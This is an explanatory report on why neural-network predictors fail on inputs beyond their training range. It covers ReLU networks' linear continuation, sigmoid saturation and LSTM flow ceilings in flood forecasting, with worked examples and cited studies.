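# How Neural-Network Predictors Fail on Inputs Beyond Their Training Range

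## What counts as an out-of-range input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of known examples. Many fields now use these networks as predictors, which turn an input or a window of past values into a numerical estimate or forecast. Hydrologists use them to estimate river flow from rainfall, weather services to forecast temperature, and diabetes researchers to estimate blood glucose half an hour ahead. The training examples always cover a limited range of conditions. Eventually an input falls outside that range, such as a storm with more rain than any in the record, and the network still returns a number because nothing in its arithmetic prevents it. The accuracy of that number depends on how the function happens to continue beyond the examples.

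### What a network computes

A network consists of small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers (the weights), adds one more number (the bias) and passes the total, z, through a fixed curve, the activation function. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer combines them into a prediction. With a single layer of m units between input and output, the whole predictor is

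f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where σ is the activation function and training sets all the a, w and b. The curve is essential. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out, stacking straight-line maps only produces another straight-line map, so without an activation function a network of any depth could never bend.

Most networks relevant to this report use one or more of four activation functions. In the last row, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable is less than z.

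| Activation | Formula | z = −3 | z = 1 | z = 3 | z = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.047 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.995 | 0.762 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | −0.004 | 0.841 | 2.996 | 30.000 |

Sigmoid and tanh are the traditional activation functions. Their slopes are almost zero for inputs far from zero, which hampers training, and Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, give this as the reason ReLU became popular in deep networks. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU that, according to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), has become standard in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that GELU approaches ReLU for large inputs. The last column shows the outputs at z = 30, where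 ReLU and GELU return the full 30, while sigmoid and tanh levelled off well before that point.

Training means choosing the weights to minimize a loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are on the training examples. A simple case is f(x) = wx with one training example, in which x = 2 and the right answer is 6. Starting from w = 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is −2 · 2 · (6 − 2) = −16. Gradient descent, the usual method, multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight becomes 2.6, the prediction 5.2 and the squared error 0.64. Training a real network repeats this step many times for thousands or billions of weights, using the average loss over the examples. Only the training examples enter that average, so training never directly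 corrects the function's output on inputs unlike them.

Practitioners usually rescale each input variable first, subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, so that all variables have a similar range around zero. Rescaling does not bring a value outside the training range back into it. If the training temperatures have a mean of 20 °C, a standard deviation of 6 °C and a maximum of 40 °C, then 44 °C becomes 4.0, which is still above the rescaled maximum of 3.3.

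### Three ways to draw the boundary

It is fairly easy to say whether an input lies beyond the training data when there is only one variable. With two or more, there are at least three reasonable boundaries, and they classify some inputs differently.

The simplest definition counts an input as out of range if at least one of its variables falls outside its training range, the interval between that variable's smallest and largest values in the training data. The in-range inputs then form a box. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition, with the term "extrapolation domain" for the region outside the box. A benchmark built on record-breaking weather uses the same definition.

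The convex hull is a tighter definition of the training range. It consists of every weighted average of the training points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For two variables, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the data.

The support is the region where the process that generates the data places inputs, which can have holes. In *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) define extrapolation as occurring when the test inputs range more widely than the support of the training distribution. They note that this definition is not completely compatible with the hull definition.

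Suppose a predictor uses the day's temperature and wind speed to estimate how fast a grass fire would spread. The training days range from 10 to 40 °C and from 0 to 60 km/h, but each is either calm (wind up to 10 km/h, at any temperature) or cool (up to 15 °C, at any wind speed). On a chart, the data form an L, with many hot days and many windy days but no days that are both hot and windy.

| New day | Box | Convex hull | Support |
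|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C, 5 km/h | inside | inside | inside |
| 25 °C, 25 km/h | inside | inside | outside |
| 38 °C, 55 km/h | inside | outside | outside |
| 44 °C, 5 km/h | outside | outside | outside |

The day with 25 °C and 25 km/h is in the hull because it is exactly halfway between a training day at 38 °C and 4 km/h and another at 12 °C and 46 km/h, though no training day resembles it. The hot windy day is outside the hull. Its sum 2 × temperature + wind is 131, while the sum is at most 90 on every training day and therefore at most 90 for any weighted average of them.

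Yet the box counts the hot, windy day as in range, because 38 °C and 55 km/h each fall within their own training ranges. This is the box's main weakness, and a serious one for a fire service.

The support classifies every row of the table correctly, but nobody knows what it is outside a made-up example. A bell-curve distribution also gives some probability to every value, however extreme, so strictly nothing lies outside its support. In practice, people instead use an outlier detector trained on the inputs. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) describes several, including the isolation forest, a set of decision trees that can separate an unusual point from the rest in only a few splits. The paper studies optimization programs that search for the input with the best predicted outcome. Such a program can easily choose an input far from the data, where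 the model wrongly predicts a good outcome.

From here on, an out-of-range input is one that fails the box test. Extrapolation is the broader term for prediction outside the region that the training data cover, including predictions for the hot windy day.

### Is everything extrapolation?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) makes an influential argument that the hull is useless for predicting when a network will fail. It starts from a theorem about points scattered uniformly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the previous N points unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about eleven trillion for d = 100. A small colour photograph from CIFAR, a standard collection of test images, has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

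A point lies in the hull only if every weighted sum of its variables, such as 2 × temperature + wind for the hot windy day, stays within the range that sum had in training. In two dimensions, few of these sums differ much from one another, but in hundreds of dimensions there are so many different sums that nearly every new point falls outside the training range of at least one.

Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took an image network that internally describes each picture with 512 numbers, and selected random subsets of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 92% of CIFAR test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 it was 21%, and with 30 essentially none. Networks classify pictures outside the hull very well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that deployed models are almost always extrapolating, and that being outside the hull doesn't mean a model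 will perform poorly.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the claim that test pictures lie outside the hull of the training examples. His networks described each picture by 128 numbers in their last hidden layer, but he found that four to eight coordinates, extracted with a second network, were enough to preserve classification accuracy. In those coordinates, the vast majority of test pictures lay inside the hull. Whether a picture counts as interpolation or extrapolation therefore depends on the coordinates used. He agrees, however, that hull membership is the wrong criterion, because accuracy was more closely related to how near a picture was to the training examples.

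I̶t̶ ̶

also matters how far outside a point lies. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that all the CIFAR-10 test images fall outside the hull of the training images, but not too far outside. A photograph that just misses the hull in one obscure combination of pixels has little in common with a flood twice as large as any on record. And for predictors with a handful of physical inputs, the hull keeps some of its value: *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) grants that a point just outside the hull can be easier to predict than one in a sparse patch inside it, but adds that in most practical scenarios points outside are harder.

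The high-dimensional argument largely doesn't apply to the box, because an input must be more extreme to leave the box than to leave the hull. Every coordinate of a weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values averaged, so the hull always fits inside the box, and any input outside the box is also outside the hull. An input can be outside the hull but still inside the box, as the hot windy day is. Ordinary inputs also seldom leave the box. If a new input comes from the same distribution as N independent training inputs, the chance that one given variable sets a new high or low is 2/(N + 1), so with d variables the chance that any does is at most 2d/(N + 1). For 100 variables and 20,000 examples, this is under 1%, whereas the hull would need eleven trillion examples to contain new inputs reliably. Leaving the box is therefore evidence that an input is unusual, and the test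 shows which variable is out of range. However, the box misses unfamiliar combinations of values, and its result depends on the choice of variables, which is also why changing the input coordinates can sometimes help a network extrapolate.

### Why the data leave the continuation open

Consider the function sin(x) and the polynomial

P(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880,

the first five terms of the sine's Taylor series. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01 everywhere. With measurements from that interval and even slight noise, one could hardly tell them apart. Past π they separate quickly:

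| x | sin(x) | P(x) |
|---|---|---|
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −0.44 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | about 796 |

A reader who knows that the data came from a wave will prefer the sine, but the measurements between −π and π do not contain that knowledge. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives a neural-network version of the example, in which a model trained on a sine over this same interval cannot predict correctly outside it.

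Adding the term c · max(0, x − π), a single ReLU unit, to any predictor creates this ambiguity. The term is zero at every training point, so the training loss is the same for every value of c, but the prediction at 2π shifts by about 3.14c. In the fire predictor, the product max(0, temperature − 15) × max(0, wind − 10) is zero on every training day and 1,035 on the hot, windy day, so adding any nonzero multiple of it changes the prediction for that day but none of the training errors. In practice, the activation function, the starting weights and the training procedure determine these multiples, and none of them is based on how fires behave.

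Dubois and colleagues point out that infinitely many predictors agree with the target throughout the box, and they assume that networks "will break" outside it. That assumption is a little stronger than their argument supports. A network may still predict correctly outside the box if its built-in tendencies happen to suit the problem, though the data alone give no reason to expect this.

The universal approximation theorem applies only to bounded regions of input, although popular accounts often reduce it to the claim that a neural network can represent any function. In Zhao's version, the activation function must be continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every continuous target, every closed and bounded region, and every error tolerance, some network with one hidden layer stays within the tolerance throughout that region. van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*,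 observes that such theorems do not rule out errors that grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input. He also shows that the restriction to bounded regions cannot simply be dropped. Over the whole input space, networks with ordinary activation functions can match any continuous function that fades to zero far away, but not functions as common as sin(x) and eˣ.

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for a network to track the sine across any bounded interval, however large, such as −100 to 100. It does not guarantee that training will find them. If the training data stop at π, those weights have the same loss as others that fit equally well up to π but give wrong values beyond it.

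### What over-generalization is not

Over-generalization means applying a pattern learned inside the training region to inputs where it no longer holds. Three other problems produce bad predictions and need different remedies.

Overfitting is a failure inside the training region. An overfitted network reproduces its training examples, including their noise, but does badly on new examples of the same kind. The standard check is to hold back part of the data from training and measure the network's error on it. This check doesn't detect over-generalization, because the held-back data cover the same range as the training data. For example, the polynomial P would score almost perfectly on any test between −π and π.

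Gradual drift is a change in the world after training. As households install heat pumps, electricity demand on a day at 0 °C rises year by year, and an old predictor increasingly underestimates it, even though 0 °C is well within its training range. Recent data and retraining usually help. An out-of-range input, by contrast, can cause errors on the first day of use, even if the underlying law hasn't changed. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) give an example in *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, using a simulated damped weight pushed by an outside force. They trained an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, while the force was steady, and it fitted the motion closely. When they changed the strength and frequency of the force but kept the same equation of motion, the forecast gradually fell out of step with the true motion. This suggests that the new force caused the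 errors but doesn't establish it, because the forecast in this second phase was also a rollout, in which each prediction becomes the next input, and rollouts can accumulate errors even when conditions stay the same.

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small alteration computed to change the network's answer, such as a photograph with a few imperceptibly changed pixels. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that such inputs lie recognizably close to the borders between categories in the network's internal representation of images. Every pixel in an adversarial image can still be within the training range. An out-of-range input such as a record flood, by contrast, occurs naturally and differs noticeably from the training data.

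### Telling an implausible output

At the moment of prediction nobody has the true answer, so it helps to have tests that an output can fail on its own. An output is implausible if it fails any of these four:

- **Impossible value.** The prediction lies outside what the quantity can be, such as negative rainfall or a relative humidity of −20%.
- **Wrong direction of response.** The prediction moves the wrong way when one input changes, as when a larger insulin dose, all else equal, raises the predicted glucose.
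- **Broken conservation law.** The predicted amounts do not balance, as when more water leaves a river basin than fell on it and was stored there.
- **Wrong order of magnitude.** The value is possible in principle but off by a factor of ten or more from anything the situation could produce, such as the flow of the Amazon in a village stream.

The direction test needs two predictions to compare, and the conservation test needs all the terms of the balance, which many predictors do not output. Engineers can also build some of these requirements into the network. Duarte and colleagues describe physics models that build conservation laws into the architecture or the loss, and consider this particularly valuable for extrapolation.

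Passing all four tests is weak evidence that a prediction is right. If a quantity is known to stay between −1 and 1, the polynomial's prediction of 11.9 at 2π is clearly wrong, but its prediction of −0.44 at 3π/2 looks reasonable, even though the true value is −1.

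## Why many networks continue in straight lines beyond the data

The training data don't determine what a network predicts beyond their range, so its predictions there depend on its structure, most of all on the activation function. Far enough from the data, the output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate as the input moves further away. This linear continuation occurs whether the true relationship is a line, a parabola or a wave.

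### One unit, one bend

With a single input x, a ReLU unit contributes a · max(0, wx + b) to the prediction. This is zero on one side of the unit's breakpoint, x = −b/w, and a straight line on the other. The slope of the whole prediction changes by a|w| at the breakpoint. A network with one layer of m units therefore has at most m breakpoints and m + 1 straight pieces, so it can approximate a curve only if it has enough breakpoints.

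The following network has three units and imitates x²:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2).

The network's output has slope 0 for negative x, 1 between 0 and 1, 3 between 1 and 2, and 5 above 2. If the training examples are x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 paired with their squares, the network fits all four exactly.

| x | f(x) | x² |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
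| 10 | 44 | 100 |
| 100 | 494 | 10,000 |

Between 0 and 3, the network's error is never more than 0.25. The network has no breakpoints past x = 2, so from there it follows the line 5x − 6 indefinitely. The difference between x² and that line is (x − 2)(x − 3). Inside the data, between 2 and 3, this difference is at most 0.25 in size, but outside the data it grows to 56 at x = 10 and 9,506 at x = 100.

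Adding more units would barely improve the prediction at x = 10. If the breakpoints are a distance h apart, the largest error inside the range is h²/4, so spacing them at 0.1 instead of 1 reduces that error by a factor of 100. But the last slope only rises from 5 to 5.9, and the prediction at x = 10 only rises from 44 to 50.3. Even with infinitely many breakpoints between 0 and 3, the continuation would be the tangent 6x − 9, which gives 51.

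The line falls short here because the target curves upward, but it overshoots a target that flattens out. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, trained a ReLU network on two years of simulated ground settlement, which slows down as it approaches 100 mm. The network fitted that data to within a few millimetres, but predicted about 290 mm for year ten, when the correct value was 99.3 mm. Continuing at the true year-two rate would have given only about 210 mm, so the network's final slope was also too steep, which shows that a close fit inside the training range does not guarantee an accurate slope at its edge.

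### Deep networks and many inputs

The same argument works for networks with many layers and many inputs, though the breakpoints are harder to count. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) presents it as follows.

For any given input, each of the network's N hidden units is either on, passing its total through unchanged, or off, passing on zero. Across the region of inputs that share the same on/off pattern, every layer just takes weighted sums and adds constants, so the whole network is affine (linear plus a constant). Each unit's state restricts the region to one side of a flat boundary, so the region is an intersection of N half-spaces and therefore convex. There are at most 2ᴺ patterns, so there are finitely many regions.

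A straight path outward from the origin can pass through only finitely many regions, and because each region is convex, the path can never re-enter one it has left. It therefore eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the output changes at a constant rate. Convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling, all common in image networks, do not change this conclusion, because they too are piecewise linear.

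The argument does not establish how far beyond the data a network's last bend can lie. A network with 100 hidden units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, and nothing so far rules out a bend far beyond the data. The extra term c · max(0, x − π) from the sine example is such a bend. Trained networks rarely have large ones because of how training works.

### Why the bends stay near the data

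Suppose the training data end at x = 3 and a unit has its breakpoint at x = 5. If the unit is on only above 5, small changes to its weights do not affect the loss, as with the extra term in the sine example, so gradient descent leaves the unit unchanged. If it is on only below 5, it is a straight line across all the data. Training may adjust that line, but the bend at 5 does not help fit the data.

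Breakpoints inside the range, by contrast, reduce the loss when they are in the right places. Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, found that breakpoints move during training to match where the target curves. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks of twelve units to x² between −3 and 3. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints actually used only rose from 10 to 12. The additional data mostly improved the positions of the breakpoints, and only between −3 and 3.

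Training does not create new breakpoints beyond the data, but some may be there from the start. Sahs and colleagues show that if the starting weights and biases come from normal distributions centred on zero, the breakpoints follow a Cauchy distribution, which has a central peak and long tails. When weights and biases have equal spread, about one breakpoint in five lies outside the interval from −3 to 3, and about 0.6% lie beyond ±100. In a wide network, each of these outlying breakpoints typically changes the slope only slightly. The share beyond a distance t shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, so the output becomes straighter further out.

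Weight decay, a common addition to the training loss that penalizes large weights, is another reason to expect a straight continuation. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) considers networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit every training point exactly. Among these, the ones with the smallest sum of squared weights must continue the straight line through the last two data points. This is because the smallest penalty for a given function depends on the total change in its slope, and a bend beyond the data would add to that total without improving the fit.

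Hanin's result assumes that the network has an extra linear term that the penalty ignores. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds the kind of network the result describes, but Hanin cites a separate result in which noise in the training labels favours the same set of networks.

For the four training points above, Hanin's theorem gives 5x − 6 on the right, the same line as the three-unit network. On the left it gives the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), which equals −2 at x = −2. The three-unit network returns 0 there, and the right answer is 4. Both networks have zero training error.

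The theorem also implies that a small error at the edge of the data can cause a much larger error beyond it. If a measurement error changes the final value from 9 to 9.5, the slope rises from 5 to 5.5 and the prediction at x = 10 rises from 44 to 48. The same measurement error would change the slope more if the data points were closer together, and less if the network did not fit every point exactly.

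### How soon the line begins

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved the best-known result on how quickly the output straightens. The result applies in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a suitable scale and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Each weight hardly moves, but there are so many weights that their tiny changes together fit the data. The trained network gives the same predictions as kernel regression, an older method that predicts from a new input's similarity to each training example, so its output can be written down and studied.

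Theorem 1 concerns a ReLU network with two layers of weights, which means one hidden layer, trained in this regime with squared loss. Choose any direction v and move outward from the origin to the point tv. Then for any further step h > 0,

[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞,

where β_v is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β_v once t reaches the order of 1/ε. In other words, the remaining error in the slope shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t, a rate that mathematicians write as O(1/t).

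Because a finite network has finitely many linear pieces, its output must eventually follow a straight line. The theorem also gives the rate at which the output approaches a line, and it applies to infinitely wide networks. These can have infinitely many breakpoints, so the proof can't rely on counting pieces.

The proof depends on which units have yet to switch. Along the path, a unit with input weights w and bias b switches when t(w·v) + b = 0, or equivalently when w·v + b/t = 0. As t grows, b/t approaches zero and the sign of w·v determines whether the unit is on. The only units still to switch are those whose weights are within an angle of about C/t of perpendicular to v, for some constant C, which is the same 1/t as in the tail of the breakpoint distribution.

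The constant in O(1/t) depends on the data, so the theorem alone does not determine whether the line starts at the edge of the training region or a thousand times further out. Xu and colleagues therefore tested this in networks of ordinary size, with two or four layers and widths from 64 to 512. The targets were quadratics, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they picked 5,000 random directions and collected 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the training region to a further ten times its range. They then fitted a straight line to each set.

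The fitted line had an R-squared, the share of the variation it accounts for, above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. The 96% figure comes from the paper's appendix, while the main text uses the word "always". A line fitted to the parabola x² between x = 1 and x = 11, the same stretch for a training radius of 1, has an R-squared of about 0.96. A threshold of 0.99 is therefore strict enough to distinguish a line from a parabola, but a slight bend just outside the data could still pass.

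Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) found a similar result in a smaller experiment, reported in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They trained plain ReLU networks on a sine wave, a line and a parabola, and the networks typically continued the trend in the data near the boundary. Adding a single layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, kept the predictions bounded.

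Wu and colleagues extend the linear result from two layers to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. They also prove that networks that multiply their layers' outputs together continue as polynomials of degree up to the number of multiplied layers. Both kinds of network can be trained on the same data, so the straight line must come from the architecture.

Theorem 1 covers inputs that move away from the origin, but an input can also be far from the data while close to the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) analyses the limit in which all the training data lie extremely far from the origin and the new input lies close to it. In this limit, the same kind of infinitely wide network continues as a quadratic rather than in a straight line. Practitioners usually avoid this case by subtracting the training mean from each input, which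 puts the origin in the middle of the data.

### When a straight line is the right answer

Even when the true relationship is linear, a straight continuation is accurate only if it has the right slope, and a ReLU network can have a different slope in every direction.

Suppose the network f(x) = a · ReLU(x) + c · ReLU(−x) is trained to fit the target 2x. If all the training examples have positive x, training sets a to 2 but doesn't change c, because ReLU(−x) is zero for every example. If c started at 0.3, the network returns 1.5 at x = −5 instead of −10. Adding one negative example would fix this, since fitting the value −2 at x = −1 requires c = −2, which makes the network correct for all x.

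Xu and colleagues prove a general version for targets that are linear in d inputs, with no constant term. In the neural tangent kernel regime, a two-layer ReLU network learns such a target exactly, at any distance from the data, from 2d examples, with one along each of d perpendicular directions and the mirror image of each. Ordinary linear regression would need only d examples because it assumes the slope is the same on both sides of the origin. When the researchers computed an infinitely wide network's predictions for 100 such training sets, the errors were zero up to rounding.

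Their Theorem 2 replaces the hand-picked examples with a condition on the training distribution. The distribution's support must contain a connected set that every ray from the origin meets, such as a cube or sphere around the origin. The network's predictions then converge to the linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows. Roughly, the data must surround the origin but need not extend far from it.

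To test the condition, they trained ordinary networks on linear targets with up to 32 inputs. They used 10,000 training examples within 5 or 10 units of zero and tested the networks as far out as 20 or 50. The errors were small across many training settings when the training data covered all directions. They were much larger when the first input was always 0.1 in training, or when some or all inputs were only positive or only negative.

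The second restriction is more informative about the networks, because no method could learn the effect of an input that never varies. Linear regression, which assumes that the target is linear, would recover the correct slopes from positive examples alone, but the networks often did not.

Missing directions are easy to overlook. In the fire example, suppose that half the training days are calm and half are cool, with each group evenly spread over its ranges. Rescaling then puts the origin at the average day, with 18.75 °C and a wind of 17.5 km/h, which is already in the empty part of the chart. Every point on the ray from there to the hot, windy day is warmer and windier than average, so no training day lies in that direction. Theorem 2 would therefore not apply, even if fire speed were perfectly linear in both variables. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about images in which camels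 appear only in deserts.

### Bends inside and outside the data

A ReLU network can also correctly continue a target made of more than one straight piece. The absolute value |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with one bend at zero. If the training interval contains zero, the data cover part of both pieces, and extending each in a straight line gives exactly |x|. Rocha and colleagues report essentially no error in this case. They argue more broadly that correct extrapolation requires the right representation.

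Success is not automatic, though. Xu and colleagues plot one network that continues |x| correctly and another, with different training settings, that does not.

Rocha and colleagues give a harder example, a sawtooth with fifty teeth, of which the training data include three. A large enough ReLU network could represent all fifty exactly, but the later bends don't appear in the data. Suppose each tooth rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over a width of 2. The third tooth ends at x = 6 on a falling slope. If the network extends that slope, it returns −4 at x = 10 and −94 at x = 100, although the sawtooth never goes below 0. A person who saw three identical teeth would probably guess a fourth, but nothing in a standard ReLU network makes it more likely to repeat the pattern.

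### The parabola with three activation functions

Most modern networks do not use ReLU alone, so it matters how far these results apply to other activation functions. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks on f(x) = x² between −3 and 3 and compared their predictions between −6 and 6. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 units and was trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, using all the data at every step. The networks differed only in their activation function, and all three fitted f closely within the training range.

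| Activation | Continuation beyond the data | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | straight line, roughly 6x − 9 on the right | about 27 at x = 6, where x² is 36 |
| GELU | straight line on both sides, with slopes of +5.50 and −5.93 | about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where x² is 40,000 |
| Sigmoid | levels off on both sides | near 20 on one side and 23 on the other |

The GELU network grew without limit in both directions. This is the surprising result, because a single GELU unit, like a ReLU unit, grows in one direction and flattens in the other.

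The explanation is that units can face either way. A unit with a positive input weight grows to the right and fades to the left, and a unit with a negative input weight does the opposite. The simplest pair, with Φ as the normal probability from the GELU formula, is

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1).

The value of 2Φ(x) − 1 approaches 1 far to the right and −1 far to the left, so the sum approaches |x| on both sides. In the trained network, the 34 units with positive input weights produced the slope on the right, and the 30 with negative input weights produced the slope on the left. A network will normally need both kinds to fit a symmetric target such as x².

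Rocha and colleagues repeated the experiment with widths from 4 to 128 and three random starts for each width. In 14 of the 15 networks, the output grew on both sides of the training data. In the other network, every input weight ended up positive, so the output became constant on the left.

Between −6 and 6, the GELU network was the closest of the three to the parabola. At x = 200, its prediction was less than 3% of the true value, so a test limited to the first range could wrongly suggest that GELU networks extrapolate well.

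The sigmoid network's output cannot grow without limit, because each of its units stays between 0 and 1. Far to the right, units with positive input weights are close to 1 and those with negative input weights are close to 0, so the output settles at the sum of the output weights of the units close to 1, plus a constant. This limit need not equal 9, the parabola's value at the edge of the data. The parabola is still climbing steeply at x = 3, so a network that fits it there has units that are still changing, and they push the output well past 9 before it levels off. The output levels off at a different value on the left because the units with negative input weights are close to 1 there instead.

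## Why other networks level off or return to an average

The sigmoid network in the last comparison levelled off because each of its units has a maximum output. Many flood predictors have the same limit, so their forecasts can stay far below the real flood however much rain falls. In other networks, an unfamiliar input barely affects the output, which drifts back towards the average of the training answers.

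### The ceiling of an LSTM

Hydrologists often use the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads a sequence one step at a time, such as one day's weather after another, and carries a memory forward in cells that each hold one number, the cell state c. At every step, each cell computes

cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g and hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ).

Here f, i and o are gates, sigmoid units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old state the cell keeps, and the input gate i sets how much of a new value g it adds. A tanh unit produces g, so g lies between −1 and 1. The output gate o sets how much of the state the cell passes on as its hidden value h. The gates and g all depend on the current input and the previous step's hidden values.

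Because o is below 1 and tanh never leaves the interval from −1 to 1, every hidden value also stays between −1 and 1. The usual output layer is linear, so the prediction is

y = b + w₁h₁ + … + wₘhₘ < b + |w₁| + … + |wₘ|.

With three cells, weights of 4, 3 and 2, and a bias of 1, the prediction always stays above −8 and below 10, whether 50 mm of rain falls or 5,000 mm. A negative river flow is clearly an error, but a flow just below 10 looks normal.

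In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) use this argument to recommend training on many rivers at once. Training determines the output weights, so a network that has to fit larger floods ends up with a higher ceiling. They trained one network on 531 US river basins together and a separate network on each basin. In the test period, 10 observed flows exceeded the joint network's ceiling, while more than 6,000 exceeded the ceiling of their own basin's network. Most researchers still train on one basin at a time, as in 122 of the 150 recent papers that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed.

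### How close the output gets to the ceiling

An LSTM may not even get near its ceiling. The product i · g is always less than 1, so a single step adds less than 1 to a cell state. If the three cells in the example start at zero, their hidden values after one day are below tanh(1), about 0.76, and the prediction is below 7.85. After two days the limit is 9.68, and after three it is 9.96. The upper limit on the prediction is therefore lower for a one-day cloudburst than for a storm that lasts several days.

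In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the ceiling and the highest prediction in a flood model for 196 Swiss catchments, the areas that drain to a river gauge. They trained five LSTMs with 64 cells each on ten years of daily weather and flow data. The LSTMs performed very well on ordinary test data, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84. This standard hydrology score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 if the squared error is the same as from always predicting the mean flow.

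The average ceiling of the five networks was 73 mm a day, with flow expressed as a depth of water over the catchment. Flows exceeded 73 mm on 66 days of the training record, and the largest flood, in August 2005, reached 183 mm a day. So the networks could not reproduce even floods that they had processed 20 times during training, which is worse than failing to extrapolate.

To find the highest flow the networks would predict, Baste and colleagues used design storms, the rainfall amounts that engineers plan for when they build dams and drains. They chose 25 catchments with a suitable weather station nearby and found 201 occasions when heavy rain had fallen there. They replaced that rain with storms lasting one, three or five days, of a size expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years.

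The highest prediction was 60 mm a day, for a storm that dropped 304 mm in one day. The largest daily rainfall in training was 234 mm. Baste and colleagues then tried an unrealistic 1,000 mm a day for three and five days, and the prediction still did not exceed 60 mm a day.

The LSTM was compared with a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a traditional model called HBV. HBV simulates stores of water, such as soil and groundwater, that release water roughly in proportion to how much they hold. The hybrid therefore has no fixed ceiling on flow, although its highest prediction, 144 mm a day, was also below the 2005 flood. In the three catchments that responded most strongly, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm. The hybrid's predicted peak flow rose by 51%, and the LSTM's by only 6%. HBV on its own mostly predicted smaller floods than the LSTM, but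 its predictions also rose more steeply with rainfall than the LSTM's.

Nobody has observed these design floods, so the comparison does not show that the hybrid's predictions are right. The hydrological argument against the LSTM is that a growing share of each extra millimetre of rain should run off as the ground fills with water, but that share shrank in the LSTM's predictions. The three catchments are also the clearest examples. Across the strongest event in each of the 25 catchments, rain increased by 43%, the LSTM's prediction by 25% and the hybrid's by 48%. The gap was smaller for the longer storms.

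### The gates matter as well

Baste and colleagues tested whether predictions level off because heavy rain pushes every cell to its limit. They counted a cell as saturated when the absolute value of tanh(c) was at least 0.9. In one-day storms, at most about three-quarters of the cells were saturated, and the number hardly changed as the storms grew. Three-day storms saturated more cells, as expected from the step-by-step limit. For most one-day storms, they found that the rain never properly entered the cells, because the input gate blocked it or the forget gate discarded most of the earlier state.

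Larger networks and more varied data helped, but the highest prediction rose less than the ceiling did. All values are in millimetres a day.

| Cells | Training data | Ceiling | Highest prediction | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Swiss | 120 | 76 | 183 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 193 | 110 | 299 |

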